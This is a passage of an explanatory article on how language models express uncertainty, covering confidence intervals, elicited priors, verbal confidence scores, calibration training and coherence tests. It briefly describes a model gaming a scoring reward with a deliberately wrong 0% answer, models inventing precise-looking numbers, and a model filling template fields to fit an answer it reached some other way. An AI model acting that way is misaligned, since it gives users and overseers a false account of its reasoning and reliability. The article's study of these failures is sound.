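If the 18th result is 2, the interval from 10^11 to 10^14 pennies widens to 10^9 to 10^16. The method works because a new question of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 18, and if it is, the widened interval contains its answer.

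Anyone can trace the added width to a record of past errors, but not the interval the model wrote. The guarantee holds only on average across questions, so coverage can be too high on easy questions and too low on hard ones. It also doesn't carry over to new kinds of questions, so a record of errors about pennies can't be used to correct a model's intervals for bridges.

### Frontier models in 2026

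FermiEval's models were small, and far stronger ones are now available. Several 2026 experiments tested intervals from newer models:

- Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, gave 11 models 1,000 questions about numbers in the news, such as the silver supply deficit for 2025, and let them search older articles.
- Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models for 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes.
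- Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had six models forecast the results of economics studies from the researchers' published plans.
- *Predictive Credit* (2026) reports on forecasts of the results of machine-learning experiments.

| Experiment | Level requested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9% to 44% |
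| Vivalt, GPT-5.1 | 80% | 65.3% |
| Vivalt, five newer models | 80% | 74.7% to 82.9% |
| *Predictive Credit* | 80% | 45.8% to 53.5% |

On the news questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, at 79.1%, and GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%. GPT-5.4's coverage was lower, at 68.2%, when the prompt asked for an interval without naming a confidence level, so a template with a field marked only "range" will probably get narrower ranges than its designer expects. Recent models do respond to the level requested. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro widened their intervals when Qin and Andriushchenko raised the level from 80% to 90% and then 95%, but by too little, so their coverage fell further short of the target at higher levels.

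Coverage was lowest for large numbers. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. The overall figures may also make the models look slightly better calibrated than they are, because models may have already known some of the answers. One sample question is about the yearly climate finance that developed countries have pledged by 2035, a figure governments had agreed in November 2024.

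### What does "95% confidence interval" ask for?

The results for population statistics are much worse than the others. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained 42.6% of the true values, GPT-5.2's contained 20.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's contained 9.5%. More reasoning effort made no consistent difference.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of this. One prompt asks for the percentage of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", with "a 95% confidence interval". In statistics, a confidence interval usually describes sampling error. If a survey of 5,000 people finds 20%, the interval is about 19% to 21%. A model could reasonably write an interval like that around its own guess of 20%, but the interval would leave out the chance that the guess is wrong. The prompt also doesn't say what counts as "extremely high". Some models asked for clarification, and Hobor and colleagues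 counted those replies as invalid, though they call them appropriate when a model has little confidence.

Conformal adjustment brought coverage close to 95% for most models and datasets. Hobor and colleagues scaled the correction to each interval's width, and say that the intervals had to become 2 to 5 times as wide. Their formula, however, extends the interval to 2 to 5 times its original width on each side of the estimate, which makes it 4 to 10 times as wide overall. They also recommend at least 15 past questions for each model and subject. With only 15 results, the rule for a guaranteed 95% interval would require a 16th, so the minimum is 19.

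### A case where the intervals were about right

The 80% intervals given by the five newer models Vivalt tested, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, contained the actual result close to 80% of the time. Errors also tended to be larger where the intervals were wider, so the width helped indicate which results were hard to predict.

Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the five and its 90% intervals covered only 73.6% of the answers to Qin and Andriushchenko's news questions. Vivalt asked the models to allow for both their uncertainty about the effect and the sampling error in the study, which avoids the ambiguity of a phrase like "confidence interval". The models also had a detailed plan of each study.

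The quantities may also have been easier to predict, because most effects were small and an interval around a small positive number would often contain the result. The models weren't relying only on this pattern, since GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was about 40% lower than the error from predicting the average effect in the other papers. But Vivalt doesn't compare the models' intervals with a simple rule, such as using the same range for every study. The results also come from only 36 papers, or 21 for GPT-6 Astra, so a moderate departure from 80% could go undetected.

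In other results, wider intervals did not reliably bring better coverage. In one set of forecasts in *Predictive Credit*, the average interval for a model's accuracy roughly doubled, from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, but coverage only rose from 59.2% to 61.3%. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), models predicted ranges for the performance of algorithms that were 8 to 27 times as wide as the true intervals, yet GPT-5's coverage was 15.4%, compared with 36.5% for ranges chosen at random. The predicted ranges were in the wrong place, so making them modestly wider wouldn't have fixed them.

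### When the data are in the prompt

A model can also give poor intervals when it has all the data it needs. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed stock. They asked for the next month's expected return and the 10th and 90th percentiles, which form an 80% interval.

Over 485 usable forecasts, this interval contained the actual return 69.3% of the time. Taking the 10th and 90th percentiles of the 120 returns in the prompt would have given 78.0%. A program can find those percentiles by sorting the list, so here the template asked the model for a number that a line of code would have supplied more accurately. (Finance executives did far worse in an earlier survey, with 36% coverage for their forecasts of the whole market.)

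Returns were above GPT-4o's intervals 19.3% of the time and below them 11.4% of the time, when each should have been 10%. Individual stocks occasionally make very large gains, and the model set its upper limits too low to allow for them. It widened its intervals when Chen, Green and colleagues asked for higher confidence levels, but the intervals stayed narrower than the historical data implied, especially at the highest levels.

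### How much data is a stated prior worth?

A miscalibrated interval can do more harm when it feeds into a further calculation than when a person only reads it. Suppose a model's prior for the cost of a bridge has a mean of $50 million, and a planner then finds that similar bridges cost $70 million on average, with a standard error of $5 million. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule weights each mean by 1 divided by its squared standard deviation. The combined estimate is $66 million if the prior's standard deviation is $10 million, but about $53 million if it is $2 million, because the narrower prior leaves the planner's data with little weight.

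In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured the quality of such priors on 178 statistics about health, jobs and company finance. They computed each statistic from a large dataset, usually after filtering it by up to three randomly chosen conditions. One example is the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above some threshold. Probably nobody has published that figure, so a model has to estimate it from related knowledge. The models, which included GPT-4o, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B, chose a type of distribution and set its parameters.

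On average, the centre of a model's prior was about as accurate as an estimate from five random records. The table shows how often o4-mini's prior, by itself and when combined with the records, came closer to the truth than an estimate from the records alone.

| Subject | Records | Prior alone closer | Prior plus records closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 37.0% | 71.4% |
| Jobs | 30 | 8.7% | 70.5% |
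| Company finance | 5 | 50.8% | 69.6% |
| Company finance | 30 | 50.8% | 81.6% |
| Health | 5 | 74.3% | 70.4% |
| Health | 30 | 37.8% | 50.4% |

The priors were therefore useful when combined with data, even where they were poor replacements for it. But these percentages include even tiny improvements, so they don't show how much the priors helped. The comparison also favours the model when a condition is rare, because the estimate from records alone starts from a flat prior, which treats every percentage as equally likely. If none of five people has a disease, that method estimates its prevalence at 1 in 7, or 14%, which a model can easily improve on.

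The models' stated uncertainty was less useful than their stated means. A model's narrower priors tended to be more accurate on health, but not reliably on jobs or company finance. If the priors were normal and well calibrated, 95% of the true values would fall within two standard deviations of the mean. For the best models, over 80% did on health and jobs, but on company finance it took three standard deviations to cover that many.

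That is still far better than the 9% to 44% that Hobor and colleagues found, although both studies drew on the same sources for jobs and health. Renda and colleagues told the models to express uncertainty about the population figure rather than the variation between individuals. That may have helped, but the two studies also used different models and questions.

Renda and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o4-mini to state distributions as parameters, as five percentiles, or as a mean and standard deviation. Neither the format nor the system prompt, temperature or reasoning effort made a consequential difference. A designer therefore can't expect to correct a model's stated uncertainty by asking for it in another format. Some formats do make mistakes easier, though. The centre of a lognormal distribution is entered as a logarithm, and the researchers warn in the prompt that entering 30 for a value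 of $30 would put the median at about $10 trillion.

### Priors in regression and risk models

Researchers have begun to use such priors in real analyses, especially where data are scarce. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025) uses them to analyze survival with glioblastoma, a brain cancer. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler and Hellton (2025) asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini for priors on what affects heart disease risk and concrete strength. They prompted the models to check and reflect on their choices, but many of the moderately informative priors were still too confident and agreed poorly with the data.

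Zou and Liu more recently tested models on regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes with each variable while the others stay fixed. The models gave a mean and a standard deviation for every effect. Claude Opus 4.7's 95% intervals contained all 10 effects in a diabetes dataset and 7 of 8 in a housing dataset, but only 4 of 10 in a breast cancer dataset. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's intervals contained 1 of the 10 breast cancer effects.

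Part of the problem was that the models' numbers mostly reflected the simple association between each variable and the outcome, without accounting for the overlap between variables. For example, houses with more rooms cost more, but they also tend to be larger, and an extra room may add little to the price of a house of a given size.

Zou and Liu then used Flash-Lite's priors on 18 datasets selected by a fixed rule, with 20 observations from each. They compared the predictions with those from the best standard prior, which assumes that effects are probably near zero. The model's priors reduced the error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six datasets, made little difference on eight, and increased the error by 9% to 57% on the other four.

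Ignoring the model's stated uncertainty limited the increase in error. On one of the four, an air quality dataset, the error was 17.5% higher with the model's standard deviations and 4.3% higher when the data determined how much weight the model's means received. On three datasets where the model's means were good, however, its own standard deviations worked 0.5% to 2.5% better.

The means were informative, mostly about the direction of effects. In three problems based on formulas from physics and economics, Flash-Lite got the sign of every relevant effect right and gave irrelevant variables a mean of exactly zero, but it got the sizes wrong. Similarly, in LEAP's results, the direction of the evidence mattered more than its exact strength.

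### Priors for variables without names

Zou and Liu also replaced the variables' names with labels such as "feature_1" and removed the description of the problem, which left the models nothing to base a prior on. Claude Opus 4.7 gave every effect a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 each time. In a regression, this prior works much like an escape value, because the estimates then depend mostly on the data. Flash-Lite also wrote means at or near zero.

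When Flash-Lite was forbidden to default to zero, it made the first effect positive in all of its answers, the second negative in 94%, the third positive in 95% and the fourth negative in 83%. The effect sizes started at about 0.20 and shrank down the list. The signs were right 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The resulting priors did worse than the best standard prior on 20 of 26 regression problems.

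This is a very clear case of confabulated precision, because the numbers depended on a variable's place in the list. The model produced them only when it had no harmless way to express ignorance, as when GPT-5.5 invented sentiments on Usman's required form.

### Priors that nobody can score

All these priors can be compared with something, such as a larger dataset. Other templates ask a model to turn a person's belief into a distribution, which has no true value to check against. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), Yongchao Huang describes a user who ends a statement of belief about a coin with "I am quite confident in this belief." The model wrote the prior Beta(5, 5), which is centred on a 50% chance of heads and carries as much weight as ten imaginary tosses, five of them heads.

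Huang treats this as a correct interpretation, but "quite confident" doesn't indicate ten imaginary tosses rather than a hundred. If the coin then lands heads 8 times in 10, the estimated probability of heads is 65% with ten imaginary tosses and 53% with a hundred. Both priors are coherent and both updates follow Bayes' rule, so checking for coherence and correct updating can't show which prior the person meant.

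Huang's *LLM-BI* (2025) proposes that a model should write both the prior and the likelihood for people without statistical training. Those users are unlikely to notice a bad Beta(5, 5) prior, but they could judge what it implies if the template stated that in plain terms. For a coin's chance of heads, Beta(5, 5) puts 95% of the probability between 21% and 79%, and someone who is quite confident that the coin is fair might well reject a range that wide.

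## Does a stated confidence score carry information?

The most common quantitative field is a single number, such as 0.87 or 95%, for the chance that the model's answer is right. It is simpler than an interval or a Beta distribution. Researchers call this number verbalized confidence when the model writes it as text, as opposed to when a program computes it from the model's token probabilities.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives each answer a score of either 95% or 85%:

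| Score | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 85% | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The score discriminates between right and wrong answers, because answers with the higher score are right twice as often. But it is badly calibrated, at 15 points too high in the first group and 45 points too high in the second, so the expected calibration error is 0.30. The Brier score is 0.31, worse than the 0.25 for stating 50% every time.

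Someone with a record of these answers could replace every 95% with 80% and every 85% with 40%. The calibration error would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.20. If both groups had been right 60% of the time, the same correction would have replaced both scores with 60%, which would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Uninformative scores get 0.5, and perfect scores get 1. The model above gets 0.71 both before and after the replacement.

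### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to express its confidence, using its actual accuracy on each type of question as the target. Tian and colleagues (2023) instead asked models for a confidence score. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that such scores could be better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback, though they were still too high when the prompt was basic. Xiong and colleagues (2024) also found that models were often overconfident, but that more capable models were less so.

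*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with counterparts that don't reason at length, on six datasets. Each model chose one of ten bands to express its confidence, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B were about equally accurate (71.8% and 72.7%), but their calibration errors were 0.129 and 0.042. Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands. On the harder NonambigQA, though, the reasoning model's error was 0.195. The paper also gives identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode on every dataset. Someone probably copied a row by mistake, so the count of 33 may be slightly off.

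Calibration improved steadily as the models reasoned, and it got worse when Yoon and colleagues removed the parts where a model explored alternatives or backtracked. Telling a model to reason about its own confidence helped only a little. A template may therefore improve calibration more by giving the model room to work on the question than by adding a "confidence reasoning" slot.

### Scores from 2026 models

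In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and a JSON form with fields for an answer and a probability. Guessing at random among four options and writing 25% each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both at 0.103.

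Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had written 82.7% beside every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall but scored 0.143, so its scores must also have separated right answers from wrong ones. Some of this was easy. A quarter of the questions were unknowable by design, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, and a model only had to recognise the type to write 25%. (The models were right about these questions more often than one time in four, so even 25% was too low.)

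*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports results for newer models in three sets of tests. The table gives the lowest and highest figures for each model's written scores.

| Model | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.025 to 0.075 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.076 to 0.222 | 0.66 to 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.087 to 0.316 | 0.67 to 0.81 |

The three models' written confidence scores separate correct from incorrect answers about equally well, but their calibration differs greatly. In the first set of tests, all three models' scores also separated them better than agreement among ten repeated answers did, though measuring agreement takes far more computation.

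Good calibration doesn't require high accuracy. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was right only 41% of the time on a test of filling gaps in proofs, with a calibration error of 0.13. GPT-5.2's overall calibration error was 0.12, but it fell to 0.008 at the model's highest confidence level, which matters most when a program accepts only very confident answers.

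The same confidence score can also mean different things from different models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a chart-reading test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both got 97.1% of the answers right, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 97.9% and Fable's was 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence was 97.8%, but it got only 84.3% right. A cut-off of 95% that suits GPT-5.6 Sol would probably reject many of Fable's correct answers and accept many of Gemini's wrong ones.

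### What does 0.87 mean?

Models use few of the confidence scores available to them. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100, on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible scores, and its three most common scores made up 78% to 92% of the total. GPT-5.2 gave a score of 95 to 42% of its answers, and 85% of those answers were right.

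A reader who has this record can take GPT-5.2's 95 to mean about 85%. An 87 is harder to interpret because the model rarely writes it. Measuring the accuracy behind a score of 87 to within one percentage point would take about 4,300 answers with exactly that score. Until then, it is safest to read 87 as "fairly high", in the same group as 85 and 90. The 7 is confabulated precision unless the number came from a calculation. For instance, averaging five runs that gave 85, 85, 85, 90 and 90 gives 87, but the average is no more exact than the scores that went into it.

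Clustering affects cut-offs too. If a model writes only 85, 90 and 95, a program that requires at least 86 accepts the same answers as one that requires at least 90, but raising the cut-off from 90 to 91 may exclude a third of them.

Still, a coarse score can be informative. The invented model at the start used only two values and had an AUROC of 0.71. Dai and Wang report AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 for the real models, though at least one of these looks wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a score of 100, and 79% of those answers were correct, compared with 78% overall. With so many ties and so little difference in accuracy, its AUROC could be at most about 0.57 on a single set of answers, but they report 0.79. Averaging over three datasets is unlikely to explain the gap.

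Shortening the confidence scale to 0 to 20 helped slightly. On a measure where 1 means that the scores separate right from wrong answers as well as the model's accuracy allows, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. When the bottom of the scale was raised to 60, the models still gave scores near the top instead of spreading them out. This suggests that the scores partly reflect habits of writing particular numbers.

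### Probabilities for biological hypotheses

Overconfidence isn't universal. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models the results of up to 16 published experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. One hypothesis was that the cancer drug encorafenib increases the activity of a certain gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The hypotheses came from three areas of biology, and half of those in each area were true.

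GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, so they usually gave true hypotheses higher probabilities than false ones. But their Brier scores were 0.288 and 0.277, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always writing 50%. Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident, which here means that their probabilities were too low on average, not too close to 50%.

The even split is partly responsible. Igoe and colleagues balanced the hypotheses deliberately, but the ordinary prompt didn't mention this. Most drugs probably have no clear effect on most genes, so a low starting probability could be sensible in a laboratory and still score badly on this test.

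Telling the models to assume a prior of 0.5 improved their calibration modestly but worsened their discrimination. One likely reason is that their own priors contained useful knowledge. Suppose a model considers one hypothesis 10% likely and another 30% likely, and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 for each. It should update to 31% and 63%. If it starts at 50% for both, it ends up at 80% for both and can no longer rank one above the other. A template that sets the same prior for every case can therefore correct the average probability while discarding information about individual cases.

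The models that wrote their probabilities as text were asked for two decimal places, which allowed barely more than 100 distinct values. Their use of fewer than 100 in 13,056 forecasts is therefore weak evidence of clustering. A comparison with a classifier that Igoe and colleagues trained to output a probability directly is better evidence. The classifier produced 18 to 50 times as many distinct values as the text-writing models, so the least varied of those models used fewer than 36.

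### How a model arrives at its score

A confidence score might reflect some evaluation of the answer, or it might just be the kind of number that usually follows the word "confidence". In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the score inside Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B.

The researchers focused on the line break directly after the answer, where the model has processed the question and answer but not yet the request for a confidence score. They replaced the model's internal activations at the line break after a high-confidence answer with those from the line break after a low-confidence answer to a different question. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed. Swapping activations between two high-confidence answers had no comparable effect.

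In another test, Kumaran and colleagues blocked the model's access to the question and answer while it wrote its score, which made little difference. With a short prompt, blocking access to the line break changed the score in about 21% of cases, roughly twice the rate in a control test. They conclude that the model evaluates an answer while producing it, stores the result and retrieves that result when asked.

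The stored evaluation contains more than the token probabilities, which explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But the written score was no better than the average token probability at predicting whether an answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

There is also evidence of a bias toward high scores that operates when the model writes the score. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, by replacing wrong answers that a model had rated highly with the right ones. In the cases analysed, the model was less confident in the right answer than in its own wrong answer. A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for about three quarters of the preference for high scores.

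Adjusting those components lowered Qwen's calibration error on one set of trivia questions from 0.492 to 0.111. Llama's fell from 0.570 to as little as 0.018, but its best Brier score came from a weaker adjustment, which gave a calibration error of 0.063. The strongest adjustment may have pushed most scores towards the same low value, which would calibrate them without making them more informative.

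The two studies are compatible, since a model could form a useful evaluation and still distort it when turning it into a number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a similar gap in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Their written confidence scores are near the maximum more than 90% of the time, even though their token probabilities separate right from wrong answers substantially better than the written scores do. None of these experiments used leading commercial models, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to them.

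### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This gives a model no reason to admit doubt, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model write a confidence score as well and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

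reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as:

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets the highest average score by stating the true probability. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average, 95% scores 0.43 and 100% scores 0.40. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

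A model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and writing 0%. The formula discourages this because the expected score, p², grows with p. The deliberate mistake scores 0, while an honest 50% answer scores 0.25 on average. Some other proper rules would favor the deliberate mistake. With a penalty based on the natural logarithm, it would still score 0, but the honest 50% answer would average 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19.

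Damani and colleagues compared the two rewards on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs, and sometimes removed one or both of those paragraphs. The last three rows come from six datasets they did not use in training.

| Test | Right-or-wrong reward | With Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
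| HotpotQA, AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other datasets, accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other datasets, calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other datasets, AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the scores carried no information. Their AUROC was 0.50 and their calibration error equalled the share of wrong answers, which is what a model would get by writing 100% every time. The Brier penalty fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy, but the calibration error of 0.21 on the other datasets is still large. The penalty makes an honest score the best one only for the training questions, so the model may not judge other kinds of question equally well.

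This does not necessarily contradict Yoon and colleagues, who found that reasoning models were better calibrated. They tested finished models, whose developers may have trained them in other ways as well, while Damani and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward on one small model. Long reasoning can improve calibration even if the usual reward for it makes calibration worse. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

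Igoe and colleagues applied the same principle to their biology questions. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a reward of 1 minus the squared error of its probability, and called the resulting models Ibis0. For the version that answers without written reasoning, calibration error fell from 0.310 to 0.032 and the AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.773. The version that reasoned first did slightly worse. (Their measure of calibration error doesn't sort answers into groups, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the others.)

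They also trained the classifier on two areas of biology and tested it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in discrimination. So training on a scoring rule can teach a model what range of probabilities to use without teaching it which hypotheses in a new field are true. Even the improvement in calibration may not carry over to real research, because all three areas had the same artificial 50% rate of true hypotheses.

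### Rescaling scores afterwards

A cheaper method leaves the model alone and corrects its scores using past outcomes, much as conformal adjustment does for intervals. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to a record of scores and outcomes:

new log odds = a × old log odds + b

The first number, a, makes all the probabilities more or less extreme, and the second, b, raises or lowers them together. If a is 1 and b is 1.39, the odds quadruple, so 20% becomes 50% and 50% becomes 80%. As long as a is positive, the scores stay in the same order.

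Igoe and colleagues fitted a and b on half of the questions in each area and applied them to the other half.

| Model | Brier score as stated | Brier score after rescaling | AUROC as stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0 without reasoning | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 |

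Rescaling removed most of the trained model's advantage. Ibis0 without reasoning led Claude Opus 5 by 0.084 before rescaling and by 0.008 afterwards. The Ibis0 classifier kept a clearer lead because it was better at telling true hypotheses from false ones, which rescaling can't improve. A team that has a few hundred past answers with known outcomes should probably try Platt scaling before training a model. But Platt scaling, like conformal adjustment, needs outcomes from the same kind of question.

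Platt scaling also can't distinguish between two answers that both have a score of 95%. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, which Dai, Teehan and colleagues built for forecasting, can, because it takes the question as input along with the score. It is a language model with only 1 billion parameters that turns a forecast from any other model into a distribution over the event's probability. The mean is the corrected forecast, and the spread indicates how uncertain that forecast is.

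Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, using both the outcomes and the human forecasts. Outcomes alone can't determine the spread. For example, Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 60%, so they fit any single outcome equally well, although the second is much narrower. The human forecasts help because wide disagreement among people suggests a wide distribution.

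On 1,614 later questions, the calibrator was generally more accurate and better calibrated than standard rescaling methods, and its spread predicted forecasting errors more reliably than the models' stated confidence did. The spread is easier to interpret for Metaculus questions, where it comes from differences between individual forecasters. For Polymarket, the researchers had only the market price, so they used its movement over time. One piece of news can move a price a long way, even if traders broadly agreed before and after it.

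## Do the numbers in a template determine the answer?

Researchers can measure calibration without knowing how a model arrived at its number. But the bridge template also lists a prior and three likelihood ratios, and a reader will assume that the final probability follows from them. The template can mislead that reader in three ways. The inputs may be unsupported, like a ratio of 4 that the model could just as easily have written as 2. The arithmetic may be wrong. Or the model may have reached its answer some other way and filled in the fields to match.

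Anyone can recompute the arithmetic. The bridge's prior of 10% and ratios of 4, 3 and 2 imply 73%. If the model enters 60% instead and hasn't made a multiplication error, something outside the fields influenced its answer. The template would give 60% if the timetable's ratio were about 1.1 instead of 2. Perhaps the model noticed that the timetable overlapped with the load test and discounted it. In that case 60% might be the better forecast, but the completed template would misrepresent how the model reached it.

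A final entry of 73% passes this check, but the fields may not have produced it. If the model had already arrived at 73%, it could have filled in any ratios that multiply to 24, such as 6, 2 and 2. To rule this out, someone has to change a field and see whether the answer changes to match. If the deck's ratio changes from 4 to 1, the final probability should fall to 40%. Neither check can show whether 4 was the right ratio.

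### Bets that lose whatever happens

Coherence tests apply the same idea to a model's answers to related questions. An early example, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), found that models often broke the rules of probability, and in systematic ways that resemble human errors.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Linus Filbry, Luckeciano Melo and Yarin Gal test newer models and treat their contradictory probabilities as bets. Suppose someone who gives an event a 35% chance will pay 35 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it happens. In one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and in another it gave an 88% chance that China would not. Buying both tickets costs $1.23, and exactly one of them pays $1, so the buyer loses 23 cents whatever China does. Philosophers call such a set of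 bets a Dutch book, and one exists whenever a set of probabilities breaks the basic rules.

Filbry and colleagues wrote 30 sets of questions, ten for each of three rules:

- The probabilities of an event and its complement must add up to 100%.
- A more extreme outcome can't be more likely than a less extreme one that includes it. Gemini gave Nvidia's share price an 80% chance of closing below $150 at some point in 2026, but a 90% chance of closing below $140.
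- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Gemini gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but a 10% chance of the death toll reaching four figures.

When every question had its own chat, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When related questions shared a chat, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B in only one of the 30.

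The rate for separate chats probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Filbry and colleagues count any discrepancy, even one percentage point, and at their temperature setting a model can give different answers to the same question. Also, at least one pair of descriptions isn't equivalent. Qwen2.5 32B gave a 70% chance that courts would block some restrictions on postal ballots and a 60% chance that they would strike them down. Both could be right, because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

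The result for shared chats is also easy to overrate. A model that has its earlier answer of 35% in context only has to subtract it from 100% to give a consistent answer. The fields of a template also share a context, so their numbers will usually agree, but this is little evidence that the model would have written the same numbers if asked for each one separately.

A Dutch book also requires the model to accept bets at the odds its probabilities imply. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that gives an event a 60% probability but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds, and reports that such contradictions are much less common in the most capable models.

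In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for a subtler mismatch by asking models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, but decides to treat only 40 of them. If those 40 turn out to have the disease more often than the other 60, the model must have used information in its decisions that it left out of its probabilities. Yamin and colleagues found such information in the models' decisions, though only a little in the strongest models' decisions.

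### Comparing an answer with its parts

A model's probabilities can also contradict each other. For example, its overall probability that the bridge opens on time may not match the probabilities it gives for the bridge passing its load test and for opening on time if it passes or fails. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the overall probability and each part in separate calls. The questions covered topics such as the reliability of a news source or the cause of a fault, and each had a known correct answer.

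The table gives the average gap between the direct answer and the answer that the parts imply. It also gives the direct answer's average error where the gap was small (at most 0.1) and where it was large (above 0.5). All figures are in log odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap | Error where gap was small | Error where gap was large |
|---|---|---|---|
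| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.41 | 1.68 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

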